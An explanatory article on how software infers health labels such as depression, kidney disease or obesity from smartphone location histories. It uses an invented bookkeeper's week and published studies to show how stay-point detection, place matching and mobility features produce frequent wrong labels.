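# Inferring Health Status from Smartphone Location Histories, and the Harms of the Labels

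## What a phone records and what counts as a health label

A location history is a time-stamped record of where a phone has been. Apps, operating systems and mobile networks all produce such records during ordinary use. Because most people carry their phones nearly everywhere, researchers and companies can use these records to infer, for instance, that a phone's owner is depressed, overweight or in treatment for addiction. A health label is a statement about a person's health, true or false, that a model or a fixed rule assigns to that person.

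Ruth, an invented example, is a 43-year-old bookkeeper for several small firms. Her phone records its position every few minutes. Over one week, it mostly moves between her home, her clients' offices and the shops, but a few stops could lead to a health label.

| When | Where the phone stayed | Label it could attract |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, Wednesday and Friday, 7:15 to 11:30 | A dialysis clinic | Kidney disease |
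| Tuesday, 19:00 to 20:30 | A church hall where Alcoholics Anonymous meets | In recovery from alcohol addiction |
| Thursday, 12:40 to 13:05 | A burger restaurant | Overweight |
| Saturday, 11:00, to the next Monday, 6:50 | Home | Likely depressed |

The four labels in the table are wrong, and a model that pooled all of them might add "unhealthy". Ruth drives her father to dialysis and works on her laptop while she waits. On Tuesdays she sings in a choir that rehearses upstairs from the Alcoholics Anonymous meeting. A colleague chose Thursday's restaurant. On Saturday Ruth painted a bedroom, and on Sunday she left her phone on the kitchen table when she went hill-walking. She does have high blood pressure, but her tablets come by post, so none of the week's stops points to it.

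### How a phone fixes its position

A phone's GPS receiver times radio signals from several satellites to find its distance from each, then calculates the position that fits those distances. According to *GPS Accuracy*, a US government page, smartphones are typically accurate to within 4.9 metres under open sky. Buildings, bridges and trees reduce accuracy by blocking or reflecting the signals.

Wi-Fi helps locate a phone where satellite signals are hard to receive. The phone lists the Wi-Fi networks and cell towers it can detect, and a location company estimates the phone's position from the list, according to *Mobile Phones*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Bluetooth signals normally carry only across a room or a building. Some shops use Bluetooth beacons to follow customers from one part of the store to another, according to EPIC's *Location Tracking*.

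The operating system combines these signals into a latitude, a longitude and a time, and passes the result to any app that has the user's permission. Google's guide for app makers, Android Developers' *Request location permissions*, distinguishes "precise" from "approximate" readings. A precise reading is usually within about 50 metres of the phone's true position, and sometimes within a few metres. An approximate reading places the phone within an area of about 3 square kilometres, equivalent to a circle with a radius of just under a kilometre. With approximate readings alone, nobody could tell Ruth's dialysis clinic from a supermarket a few streets away, though the readings might still show that her phone spent the weekend near her home. Even a precise reading can put the phone in the building next door. The map can also be wrong. *GPS Accuracy* lists mislabelled businesses among the errors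 that mislead people whose GPS hardware is working well.

The mobile network keeps a separate location record because it must track which tower can reach the phone. With three or more towers, an operator can usually locate the phone to within about a kilometre, according to EFF's 2021 figures, and some newer networks can obtain the phone's own GPS coordinates. Apple's *Limit precise location from cellular networks* gives a street address as an example of what an operator may be able to determine. A setting on a few recent Apple devices limits the operator to something like a neighbourhood. Boost Mobile is the only US carrier that supports the setting, which doesn't affect the location data apps receive.

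How often a phone's position is recorded varies just as much. In 2010 Malte Spitz, a German privacy advocate, used privacy law to obtain his operator's records about him. The Conversation reported that they held 35,000 references to his location over six months, or one every seven or eight minutes on average. For apps, the rate depends on the permission. An Android app with foreground access can read the location only while the app is on screen or running a service that shows a standing notification. An app with background access can read it at any time, at the same precision. A weather app limited to foreground access therefore leaves gaps in the record, and an analyst who sees only that record cannot tell whether Ruth stayed in on Sunday or just didn't open the app.

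### Who holds the record

Several companies can each hold a location history for the same phone. *The World of Geolocation Data* (2020), an infographic from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), shows the main holders. The carrier has the cell tower records. The maker of the operating system, usually Apple or Google, may have a history because it provides location services. Apps receive positions for maps, weather or ride-hailing, and many share them with partners that detect fraud, measure audiences or target advertisements. These partners often get the data directly through a software development kit, which is ready-made code that the developer builds into the app.

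Location data also reaches organisations that the phone's owner has no dealings with, including advertising networks, hedge funds, resellers of consumer data and government buyers. One route is through advertising. When an app has space for an advertisement, it sends details of the device to an advertising company, and some companies sell the location data they gather this way, according to EPIC. The advertising identifier, a resettable code on the phone, lets a buyer combine records from different apps into one history. The code doesn't contain the owner's name, but EFF considers it often trivial for data brokers, companies that collect or buy personal data and sell it, to link the two, for instance through an email address the owner typed into an app.

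Few phone owners could list who has their location history. Boutet and Morel (2025), in *I'm Not for Sale*, surveyed 99 engineering students aged 20 to 26 and found that about 54% underestimated how many apps they had allowed to see their location. These students had taken courses in data science and European privacy law, so the general public may well do worse, though a single class is weak evidence about other people.

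### Disclosed, observed and inferred data

OECD's *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data* divides personal data into volunteered data, which people disclose themselves; observed data, which someone records about their activity; and inferred data, which someone derives by analysis. If Ruth types her blood pressure into a health app, she volunteers it. Her phone's coordinates are observed data, and OECD lists mobile-phone location as an example of that category. The label "kidney disease" is inferred if someone derives it from her mornings at the clinic, and OECD's examples of inferred data include a person's risk of developing a disease. OECD rates people's awareness of inferred data as low, compared with medium for location sensors they have switched on themselves.

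Boutet and Morel's results fit that rating. When their students explored real location traces together with the conclusions software drew from them, 57% were surprised at how much it could infer. Inferred data are also harder to obtain. The OECD notes that European data-protection authorities interpret the EU's right to data portability, which lets people obtain their data and take them elsewhere, as covering volunteered and observed data but not inferences. Ruth could therefore use that right to request her coordinates without ever seeing the label.

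Software can infer health labels from location histories in two ways. One, visit-based inference, relies on the kind of place a person visits. The software finds stay points, which are spots where the phone remained within a small radius for longer than a set time, and then looks up what is there. A person who spends three mornings a week at a dialysis clinic gets the label "kidney disease". *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (Primault, Boutet and colleagues, 2018) describes the extraction as quite easy with simple clustering algorithms, and lists the hospital where someone is a patient among the sensitive places it can expose.

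Pattern-based inference relies on how a person moves, regardless of which places they visit: how long the phone stays at home, how many different places it goes, and how regular its days look. Ruth's 44 hours at home would yield the label "likely depressed" whether her home was a flat or a farmhouse. Primault and colleagues recount an example from outside health, in which an analyst compared the idle periods of taxi drivers with the five daily Muslim prayer times and picked out drivers who might be Muslim, without any record of a visit to a mosque. Ruth can keep the clinic out of her history by switching her phone off for the morning, but she can't easily hide the general pattern of her weeks.

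### "Overweight", "obese" and "unhealthy"

Researchers need something to compare a label with to find out whether it is right. For weight, they nearly always use the body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. WHO's *Obesity and overweight* (2025) defines an adult as overweight at a BMI of 25 or more and as obese at 30 or more. By that definition, 43% of the world's adults were overweight in 2022, including the 16% who were obese. In WHO's Region of the Americas, 67% were overweight.

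The BMI categories impose sharp cutoffs on a continuous quantity. *Adult BMI Categories*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists a person 5 feet 9 inches tall as having a healthy weight at 168 pounds and as overweight at 169. BMI cannot distinguish fat from muscle and bone or show where the fat is, but the CDC still considers it a good indicator of body fat for most people and a cheap, reliable way to screen them.

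BMI is a much weaker measure for any one person. Milanese, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *The WHO BMI System Misclassifies Weight Status in Adults*, measured the body fat of 1,351 adults in northern Italy with an X-ray scan. Of those classed as overweight by BMI, 53.4% belonged in a different category by body fat, most of them in the normal one. Of those classed as obese by BMI, 34% were only overweight by body fat. All the participants were white and from one region, and other research has stressed the opposite error, in which people with a normal BMI have excess fat, so the direction of the error may differ in other populations. In *Definition and diagnostic criteria of clinical obesity* (2025), a commission of 58 experts recommended using BMI for screening and for studying populations, "rather than as an individual measure of health". It also distinguished clinical obesity, where excess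 fat already impairs organs or daily activities, from preclinical obesity, where it does not. Even a location model that predicted BMI perfectly would not show whether a person has too much fat or whether that fat has done any harm.

"Unhealthy" is a worse label because it has no agreed test. WHO's founding definition describes health as a state of "complete physical, mental and social wellbeing". *Concepts of health in different contexts* points out that the word "complete" would permanently exclude many people with a chronic illness or a disability. *Health and disease as practical concepts* discusses critics who object that the definition is unusable for scientific measurement.

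Even narrower definitions of health disagree about who is healthy. *Assessing metabolic health in a general population* applied three definitions of metabolic health to 20,581 people in the Norwegian city of Tromsø. One allowed a healthy person a single abnormal result out of four, and another allowed none. If Ruth's only problem is her blood pressure, she is healthy by the lenient definition and unhealthy by the strict one. *Changing diagnostic criteria and their impact on metabolic syndrome* reports that metabolic syndrome, a cluster of risk factors for heart disease and diabetes, affects 17.7% of one Finnish population by one set of criteria and 43.0% by another. Weight can't stand in for health either. *Medical Nutrition Education for Health, Not Harm* cites US research in which almost half of overweight adults had healthy blood pressure, blood fats and related markers, while 30% of adults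 with a "healthy" BMI did not. A company that sells the label "unhealthy" can define the word however it likes, and nobody can then show that the label is wrong.

### How researchers score a label

When researchers have a reference, such as a BMI measurement or a depression questionnaire, they count how often the model's label matches it. For example, if they run a model on the location histories of 200 people, 50 of whom have depression according to the questionnaire, they count how many of the 200 labels match the questionnaire results.

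| | Has depression | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model assigns the label | 40 | 20 |
| Model does not | 10 | 130 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 130 of 150, or 87%. Some papers instead report a true positive rate, which is sensitivity, and a false positive rate, which is 100% minus specificity. Primault and colleagues cite an experiment that used campus Wi-Fi to guess how students who met were connected. It had a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 20%, so its sensitivity was 60% and its specificity 80%.

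Neither figure measures how likely the label is to be true, which matters most to someone who has received it. That probability is the positive predictive value, here 40 of 60, or 67%. It falls when the condition is rarer in the population, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity, or twice their product divided by their sum. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either of the two is low. In the example it is 0.73. The calculation does not include the 130 people whom the model correctly did not flag.

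The model's accuracy, the share of all 200 people it classified correctly, is 85%. That is only 10 percentage points above the 75% that a model would score by never assigning the label to anyone. Easy cases can inflate accuracy in other ways. A program called Placer, which sorted places into 14 kinds, was right 73% of the time, but Primault and colleagues attributed this mostly to homes and workplaces, the easiest places to recognise.

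Most models produce a score, and someone sets the threshold above which the label applies. Lowering the threshold correctly labels more people with depression but also wrongly labels more people without it. The area under the curve (AUC) measures the model's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The AUC alone is not enough to work out how many people a company will label wrongly, because that number depends on the threshold the company picks.

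Correlation applies when both quantities are matters of degree, such as hours spent at home and points on a depression questionnaire. It runs from −1 to 1. Zero means the two have no straight-line relation, and a positive value means they tend to rise together. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. If time at home and depression scores had a correlation of 0.5, time at home would account for a quarter of the variation in scores.

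## Labels from the places a person visits

Visit-based inference produces a health label in five steps. Software finds the spots where a phone stayed, matches each spot to a place on a map, looks up what kind of place it is, attaches a personal trait to that kind of place, and adds up the evidence over repeat visits. A mistake at one step carries into the next. In *Where You Go Matters*, Baron and Musolesi (2020) built all five steps into an iPhone app, TrackingAdvisor, and asked its users what they thought of the results. Newer systems do some steps better but follow much the same sequence.

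People can recognize some types of places from location data without special skills or software. In *I Know Where You Live* (2016), Liccardi, Abdul-Rahman and Chen showed 45 people the location points attached to strangers' tweets and asked which were home, work, leisure or transport. The participants guessed fairly accurately, even from a plain table of one day's points.

### Finding the stay points

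The standard algorithm for finding stay points has two settings, a distance threshold and a time threshold:

1. Sort the phone's points by time and take the first one as the anchor.
2. Add each later point to the anchor's group until one falls farther from the anchor than the distance threshold.
3. Measure the time between the first and last points in the group.
4. If it reaches the time threshold, save the group as a stay point. Its position is the average of the group's coordinates, and its first and last times are the arrival and departure. Start again from the point that fell outside.
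5. If it doesn't, drop the anchor and start again from the next point.

*Mobility-Embedded POIs* (2026) identifies stay points using thresholds of 100 metres and 5 minutes. Suppose Ruth's phone records a point every five minutes on Thursday. At 12:35 she is still 300 metres from the burger restaurant. The 12:40 point, recorded at the restaurant, is too far away to join the group anchored at 12:35, so the algorithm drops that anchor. The six points from 12:40 to 13:05 lie within a few metres of each other, and the 13:10 point is down the road. The group lasts 25 minutes, which is over the 5-minute threshold, so it becomes a stay point.

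The distance and time thresholds determine which stops are detected. *Stay-point Identification as Curve Extrema* (2017) lists published thresholds of 20 to 200 metres and 50 seconds to 20 minutes. *IBAD* (Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi, 2026), a system that detects unusual days in people's routines, requires 30 minutes, so it would miss Ruth's lunch, but any of these settings would detect her mornings at the clinic.

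Short time thresholds detect brief visits but also produce false ones. Baron and Musolesi used thresholds of 3 minutes and 100 metres, and found many stay points where users had only been passing by. Some users had walked slowly through an area, and others had travelled so fast that the app recorded a burst of points close together. The researchers added filters to discard such stay points, including any with an average speed above 1 metre per second.

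Inaccurate location readings are another source of error. SafeGraph's *Determining Points of Interest Visits From Location Data*, a technical guide from a company that sells data about places, warns that a phone without GPS or Wi-Fi can report a position with an error margin of more than a kilometre. If someone moves house and takes their router, phones near it may appear to be at the old address. SafeGraph deletes readings that are imprecise, involve impossible jumps or look like driving before it groups the rest.

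Even a perfect stay point describes where the phone was, and the phone isn't always with its owner, as Ruth's hill-walk on Sunday shows. Gaps in the record can also mislead. Azarijoo and colleagues let a stay continue through gaps of up to 12 hours, so that a night at home without location data counts as one visit. If Ruth switched her phone off at home before a medical appointment and switched it on again when she got back, the same setting would make the record show her at home all morning.

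### Matching a stay point to a place

The simplest way to name a stay point is to pick the nearest place in a database. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) still uses this method for Boston and New York, with a limit of 100 metres. The median distance between a stay and its assigned place was 20.6 metres. Saxena, Alkhadra and colleagues (2025) note in *POIFormer* that smartphone locations are typically off by about that much indoors or among tall buildings, and that a dense city centre can have more than 50 places within 100 metres. The nearest-place rule may be good enough for counting visitors across a city, where some errors cancel out, but it is much riskier for making a claim about one person.

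The rule also favours small businesses. Many databases store a place as a single point at its centre, and the centre of a small business is often closer to a phone than the centre of the large one next door. SafeGraph found that small shops therefore pick up visits that belong to their bigger neighbours. Many supermarket shoppers could be recorded as visiting a small clinic next door. Using building outlines instead of points helps, but GPS drift can still place the phone in the wrong building. Widening the outlines to allow for drift creates new errors, because a phone in a car stopped at a red light then counts as a visit to the business on the corner.

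Better methods rank the candidates. SafeGraph's model compares every pair of nearby places, using their distance from the stay point, the kind of business and the hour, and picks the place that wins the most comparisons. At 11 p.m. a bar is likely to rank above a supermarket. POIFormer, developed by Saxena and colleagues, also uses where the person went before and afterwards, and when people in general visit each kind of place. They tested it on simulated residents of Los Angeles and on 81 real people in and around Lausanne, Switzerland, who had confirmed where they went.

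| Share of stays matched to the right place | Los Angeles, simulated, with added location error | Lausanne, real | Lausanne, with added location error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest place | 26% | 90% | 69% |
| SafeGraph | 70% | over 99.9% | 93% |
| POIFormer, by Saxena and colleagues | 72% | 92% | 92% |

Most of the improvement in Los Angeles comes from abandoning the nearest-place rule, and POIFormer adds only two percentage points to SafeGraph's result. The gap is wider when each method can name five places: POIFormer included the right one 97% of the time, compared with 84% for SafeGraph. So even when software can't tell which business someone visited, it can often produce a short list that includes the right one. However, the Los Angeles figures come from simulated people and location errors, and real dense cities may be easier or harder.

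Better matching doesn't necessarily make health labels more accurate. Suppose there is a bakery next to Ruth's dialysis clinic. The nearest-place rule might match her visit to the bakery, and she would not get the label "kidney disease". A model that also considers the visit's length would correctly choose the clinic, because few people spend over four hours in a bakery, but it would then give Ruth the kidney disease label, which is wrong.

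Shared buildings remain a problem for all these methods, which use latitude and longitude but not the floor. In SafeGraph's data, businesses enclosed within a larger site, such as shops in a mall, get no visit counts of their own. One shopping centre in Rochester, New York, has 32 tenants, including a neurology practice, a plastic surgeon, dentists and a wine shop. Nineteen of them share a map outline with another business, so they generally can't be told apart. The same problem affects Ruth's choir, which meets at the same coordinates and hours as the Alcoholics Anonymous meeting downstairs.

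### From a place to a trait

Once software has a place, it can look up the category. Foursquare, one of the databases behind TrackingAdvisor, has more than 900. Baron and Musolesi matched most kinds of trait to these categories by hand. Several of their rules concern health or addiction:

| Kind of place | Trait |
|---|---|
| Medical centre | Injuries |
| Hospital or emergency room | Injuries, surgery |
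| Pharmacy | Drugs and medication |
| Gluten-free restaurant | Eating disorders |
| Bar or pub | Alcohol, listed under addictions |

A bad rule mislabels people even when the coordinates are precise. For example, a rule that infers an eating disorder from visits to a gluten-free restaurant would mislabel many customers who have coeliac disease, which is not an eating disorder, and others who are having dinner with someone who has it.

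Applied to Ruth's week, TrackingAdvisor's rules give rather different labels from the ones she started with:

| Stay point | Category | Trait under TrackingAdvisor's rules | What Ruth was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mornings at the clinic | Medical centre | Injuries | Waiting for her father |
| Tuesday evening | Church | Religious belief | Singing in a choir |
| Thursday lunch | Restaurant | Eating out | Eating out |
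| The weekend | Home | None | Painting, then hill-walking |

The label "kidney disease" would require the database to have a separate category for dialysis clinics. "In recovery from alcohol addiction" would require a timetable of meetings to compare with the time of her visit, and "overweight" would require a rule that people who eat at burger restaurants are overweight. This method can't produce "likely depressed", because that label depends on how long she stayed at home. The same location history can therefore produce different health labels depending on who wrote the rules.

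The rules also don't account for why a person visits a place. Baron and Musolesi point out that someone who regularly goes to a hospital may work there, and that a person may use a drugstore mainly to buy snacks. At the church hall, rules that use a meeting timetable would make Ruth's choir look like recovering alcoholics, while rules without one would make people who attend the meeting look like churchgoers.

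Recent systems try to infer what a person was doing before they assign a label. Azarijoo and colleagues note that a map records the physical feature at a phone's location rather than the activity there. They gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the places near each stay, the time and length of the stay, and a summary of where the person usually went. The model sorted 18,739 stay points from 70 people in Beijing into activities and classed 328 of them, or 1.75%, as "Health". This count does not measure how often the label was correct.

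One of its instructions was that long, regular daytime stays away from home should normally count as "Work". This should keep many nurses and receptionists from being mistaken for patients, but it could also hide some patients. For example, the location history of someone who has dialysis for four hours, three mornings a week, looks a lot like that of someone with a part-time job.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trip Purpose Inference from GPS Trajectories via POI Semantic Zones*, took a more statistical approach to 81.7 million stay points from 426,875 phones in Los Angeles. For stops other than home, work and school, their method multiplies three quantities for each possible activity:

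- how strongly the surrounding places suggest it;
- how often people start it at that hour, according to a travel survey;
- how often it lasts about that long, with an adjustment because GPS stays tend to be shorter than the visits people report.

The activity with the highest score becomes the label, and its share of the total score is the method's confidence. For example, a score of 0.06 for "Healthcare" against a combined 0.04 for all other activities would give 60% confidence. The method reached 50% confidence for 41.7% of these less routine stops, compared with 83.1% for home, work and school.

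This improves on rules that label every stop with no indication of doubt, since a user of the data can discard the weakest guesses. But Yang and colleagues had no record of what the phones' owners were doing, so they couldn't check individual labels. Instead they compared the overall mix of activities, start times and durations with the travel survey. Their method came closer to the survey than an earlier one did, though they had tuned it to match that same survey. They also tested whether the labels were stable, although a stable label can still be wrong. When they shifted the coordinates by random errors of about 10 metres, 92% of "Healthcare" labels stayed the same. When they made the map incomplete by deleting a random tenth of its places, 79% did.

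Neither system identifies an illness. Yang and colleagues have a separate category for "Caregiving", which would suit Ruth, but a phone's location in a clinic waiting room gives little indication of whose appointment it is.

### Adding up repeat visits

A single stop at a clinic is weak evidence, so software combines visits. *Living in a pandemic* (2021), a study of movement in the US, groups a person's stops into one location when the stops are close enough together to be the same place. TrackingAdvisor collected traits from all the places a user had visited and ranked a trait higher when it came from more places and more visits.

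Repeated visits can correct random errors in place matching. Suppose software identifies the clinic correctly on 70% of Ruth's visits, and the errors are independent. The chance that most of her matches are right is 78% after three visits in one week and 94% after 13 visits in a month. In practice, the errors are often not independent. If the database places the clinic on the wrong side of the street, the software may make the same mistake every time.

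Recording more visits doesn't help the software identify who is ill. Ruth and her father both take their phones to his dialysis appointments, and the two phones produce practically the same record at the clinic. Each further appointment makes both of them look more like kidney patients, so the software assigns Ruth a false label with increasing confidence. The same happens to anyone who works at a clinic or regularly visits a relative in hospital, unless the software has another way to recognise them.

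### What TrackingAdvisor's users made of their labels

Baron and Musolesi ran their study over three months. Of the 81 people who installed TrackingAdvisor, 69 kept it for at least two weeks and entered the analysis. They were unpaid volunteers, nearly half of them in the UK or the US. The app collected 205,143 location points and found 12,786 visits to 2,467 places. It attached 19,578 traits to those places, or 4,867 after it combined recurring ones.

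Users could confirm a visit, correct the place or delete the visit. On average they responded to 38.7% of visits. They reported that 57% of the visits were correct, 16% were at the wrong place and 27% were not visits. Excluding the false visits, these figures give about 78% correct, although the paper gives 73.3%. When users corrected a place, the median distance between the right place and the one the app had recorded was 94 metres.

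Users then judged whether each trait was relevant to the place, whether it was important to them, and how sensitive it would be to share with third parties such as advertisers.

| Question | All traits | Health traits | Who rated the health traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the place? | 75% very, 14% somewhat, 11% not | 92% somewhat or very | 9 people, 74 ratings |
| Important to you? | 49% very, 37% somewhat, 14% not | 31% not | 8 people, 60 ratings |
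| Sensitive to share? | 17% very, 47% somewhat, 36% not | 61% very | 8 people, 54 ratings |

The first two rows show that users nearly always agreed that a health trait suited the place, but called almost a third of the health traits unimportant to themselves. Baron and Musolesi attribute this to the app inferring many things from one place, only a few of which fit the user and the purpose of the visit.

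Users might well rate a correct label unimportant, such as one about eye care for someone with mild short-sightedness, so the 31% is not an error rate. The ratings also came after two rounds of filtering. Users judged traits only for visits they had confirmed, and rated importance and sensitivity only for traits they had judged relevant. Baron and Musolesi acknowledge that advertisers rarely have such confirmation and must rely on the location data alone. Advertisers' labels would therefore be based on many of the wrong places and false visits that TrackingAdvisor's users had removed.

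Users rated health very sensitive more often than any other category, ahead of socio-economic status at 58%, ethnic affinity at 50% and religious belief at 32%. Only eight people rated health traits, so one or two with strong views could have changed that order. The raters also agreed about importance little more than chance would predict, scoring 0.006 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

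The health traits that mattered most to people tended to be the ones they least wanted to share. The correlation between importance and sensitivity was 0.78 for health traits, compared with 0.23 for everyday activities such as shopping or eating out.

The app also showed users which visits had produced each trait. Users rated these explanations "very useful" 55% of the time, "useful" 39% and "not useful" 6%. Such a list would show straight away that Ruth's supposed kidney disease was inferred from her father's appointments.

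## Depression and anxiety labels from patterns of movement

A model can label someone "likely depressed" without knowing what any place on the map is. *The Association Between Home Stay and Symptom Severity in Major Depressive Disorder* (Laiou, Kaliukhovich and colleagues, 2022) studied 164 people with recurrent depression in the UK, the Netherlands and Spain. To disguise the data, the researchers added a random number to each person's latitudes and longitudes, using the same number for all of that person's points. This put the points in the wrong places on a map but kept almost the same pattern, so the researchers could still calculate how much of each day a person spent at home.

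For a pattern-based model, Ruth's weekend at home, which TrackingAdvisor's rules ignored, is some of the best evidence in her week.

### Turning coordinates into features

In *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior*, Saeb, Zhang and colleagues (2015) defined several measures that later studies adopted. Their software first discards readings taken while the phone was moving faster than 1 km/h. It groups the rest into clusters, adding clusters until every point is within 500 metres of its cluster's centre. Apart from "home", the clusters have no names or categories. Home is the cluster where the phone spends the most time between midnight and 6 a.m., provided it is also one of the person's three most visited.

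The software then calculates features, which are numbers that summarise the person's movement:

| Feature | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Home stay | Share of time at the inferred home | Time at home ÷ total time |
| Location variance | How widely the person's positions are spread | log(σ²lat + σ²long) |
| Location entropy | How evenly time is spread over places | −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ |
| Normalized entropy | The same, adjusted for the number of places | Entropy ÷ log N |
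| Circadian movement | How closely movement follows a 24-hour rhythm | log(Elat + Elong) |

Here σ² is the variance of the latitudes or longitudes, pᵢ is the share of time spent at place i, and N is the number of places. To find E, the software treats latitude over time as a mixture of waves and averages the strength of the waves that repeat every 23.5 to 24.5 hours. It does the same for longitude. Someone who leaves for work and comes home at the same times every day has high circadian movement.

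Suppose that in an ordinary week Ruth spends 70% of her time at home, 20% at clients' offices that fall into one cluster, and 10% at the clinic. Her neighbour Tom, also invented, is on leave with a new baby. He spends 95% of his time at home, 4% at his mother's and 1% at a shop. With natural logarithms, their entropies are:

- Ruth: −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80
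- Tom: −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.04 ln 0.04 + 0.01 ln 0.01) = 0.049 + 0.129 + 0.046 ≈ 0.22

The maximum entropy for three places is ln 3, or about 1.10, so their normalized entropies are 0.73 and 0.20. Entropy doesn't depend on which place takes up the time, so Tom's unnormalized entropy would also be 0.22 if he spent 95% of the week at an office.

Studies calculate these features differently. Laiou and colleagues counted a phone as at home within 60 metres of its usual night-time position, while *Using Smartphone GPS Data to Detect the Risk of Adolescent Suicidal Thoughts* uses 200 metres. A trip to a shop 150 metres away lowers home stay only under the first definition. Night workers are a bigger problem, because a nurse on permanent nights could have the hospital recorded as home. Saeb and colleagues avoided this error only because none of their participants worked nights.

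### Why low entropy might accompany depression

Depression often causes fatigue and a loss of interest in activities, so a depressed person may go out only when they have to. They then spend more of their time in one place, which raises home stay and lowers entropy. Staying in may also make depression worse. *Longitudinal Relationships Between Depressive Symptom Severity and Phone-Measured Mobility* cites surveys that found effects in both directions.

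Many things besides depression keep people at home. Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, mention childcare, working from home and flu. The causes can be hard to separate. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* describes a study of people with spinal cord injuries in which those who visited fewer places were more depressed, although their injuries presumably limited their outings.

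Employment and age can affect time spent at home more than depression does. In the data from Laiou and colleagues, employed participants spent a median of 19.7 hours a day at home, compared with 22.6 for those without a job. The researchers also estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant, measured in standard deviations, which reflect how much people typically differ. Having a job lowered time at home by about 0.45 standard deviations. An increase of one standard deviation in age raised it by 0.24, and the same increase in depression score raised it by only 0.10. All the participants had a history of depression, so the study compared people with more and less severe symptoms rather than ill and healthy people. Still, a model that doesn't account for employment could easily label people as depressed when they are only unemployed.

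### Early results and the pooled evidence

The first results looked strong. Saeb and colleagues recruited 40 American adults through Craigslist in 2013 and recorded their phones' positions every five minutes for two weeks. The participants also completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depressive symptoms from 0 to 27. Only 18 supplied enough location data to analyse. Their depression scores correlated at −0.58 with normalized entropy and −0.63 with circadian movement. A model using normalized entropy alone distinguished the nine people who scored 5 or more from the nine who scored less with 86.5% accuracy.

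However, a score of 5 indicates only mild symptoms, and the sample was very small. With 18 people, a correlation of −0.58 is compatible with a true value from about −0.16 to −0.82.

Saeb, Lattie and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between mobile phone location sensor data and depressive symptom severity*, repeated the analysis on 10 weeks of phone location data from 48 students in a computer science class. The abstract gives correlations with depression scores of −0.43 to −0.46 for location variance, entropy and circadian movement, though the detailed results give −0.48 for circadian movement. Each feature therefore accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores. These figures come from the 38 students who completed the questionnaire at the end of the study. Only the number of places visited had a statistically significant correlation with scores from the start.

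The researchers expected weekends to be more informative, because people then have more choice about whether to go out. The correlation with entropy was stronger at weekends (−0.55) than on weekdays (−0.34), though the sample was too small to test the difference. Laiou and colleagues found the reverse for home stay, with a clear link on weekdays and no statistically significant link at weekends. A model based on the first study would therefore give Ruth's quiet weekend more weight than a model based on the second.

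Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues (2024), in *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms*, combined 19 studies with 2,930 participants, including both of the studies by Saeb's group. Most of the pooled correlations are far smaller than the early ones:

| Feature | Saeb and colleagues, 38 students | Pooled correlation (95% confidence interval) | Variation accounted for |
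|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | −0.18 | −0.25 (−0.29 to −0.21) | 6% |
| Normalized entropy | −0.44 | −0.17 (−0.29 to −0.04) | 3% |
| Location variance | −0.43 | −0.17 (−0.26 to −0.06) | 3% |
| Entropy | −0.46 | −0.13 (−0.23 to −0.04) | 2% |
| Number of places | −0.44 | −0.11 (−0.18 to −0.03) | 1% |
| Home stay | 0.43 | 0.10 (0.00 to 0.19) | 1% |
| Circadian movement | −0.48 | −0.36 (−0.71 to 0.12) | Unclear |

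Total distance had no significant correlation with depression among the 38 students, but it has the most reliable correlation in the pooled data. The correlation for circadian movement, which was the strongest among the students, varies so much between studies that its true value could be zero. Home stay, the basis for Ruth's label, accounts for about 1% of the variation in depression scores.

Even these estimates may be too high. Terhorst and colleagues found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, which would inflate most of the averages. None of the 19 studies had a plan registered in advance, and only four were large enough to detect a correlation of 0.20 reliably. Half of the published papers didn't explain how the researchers had dealt with possible sources of bias. Terhorst and colleagues still consider GPS features a promising addition to existing assessments,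 but want confirmatory studies before clinical use.

*A Systematic Review of Location Data for Depression Prediction* (Shin and Bae, 2023), an earlier review of 31 studies, was more positive and listed home stay and entropy among the most consistent signals. Shin and Bae counted how often studies found a significant correlation, whereas Terhorst and colleagues averaged the sizes of the correlations. A correlation can be significant in many studies and still be too weak to identify who is depressed.

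### The University of Virginia study of social anxiety

*Predicting Social Anxiety From Global Positioning System Traces of College Students* (Boukhechba, Chow and colleagues, 2018) used the locations of 228 University of Virginia undergraduates, recorded every 150 seconds for two weeks. The students had already completed a questionnaire that scores social anxiety from 0 to 80, and a score of 34 or more counted as high. The researchers combined movement patterns with types of place, which they looked up in OpenStreetMap, a public map database.

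At weekends, the highly anxious students spent an average of 595 minutes a day at home, compared with 469 for the others. They spent 16 minutes in other people's houses, compared with 65. Anxious students also divided their time less evenly between types of place, as measured by entropy. The correlation between entropy and anxiety was −0.64 on weekdays and −0.57 at weekends according to the main text, but −0.67 and −0.51 according to the abstract.

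A neural network then predicted an anxiety level from each day's movements and took the most common prediction for each student. When the researchers trained it on all but one student and tested it on the one left out, it classified 85% of students correctly. When they left out groups of students instead, accuracy was 81%. Each group contained equal numbers of high and low scorers, so guessing would have given 50%. The network did less well at predicting exact scores. Its typical error in the group test was 7.7 points, compared with roughly 9 for giving every student the average score.

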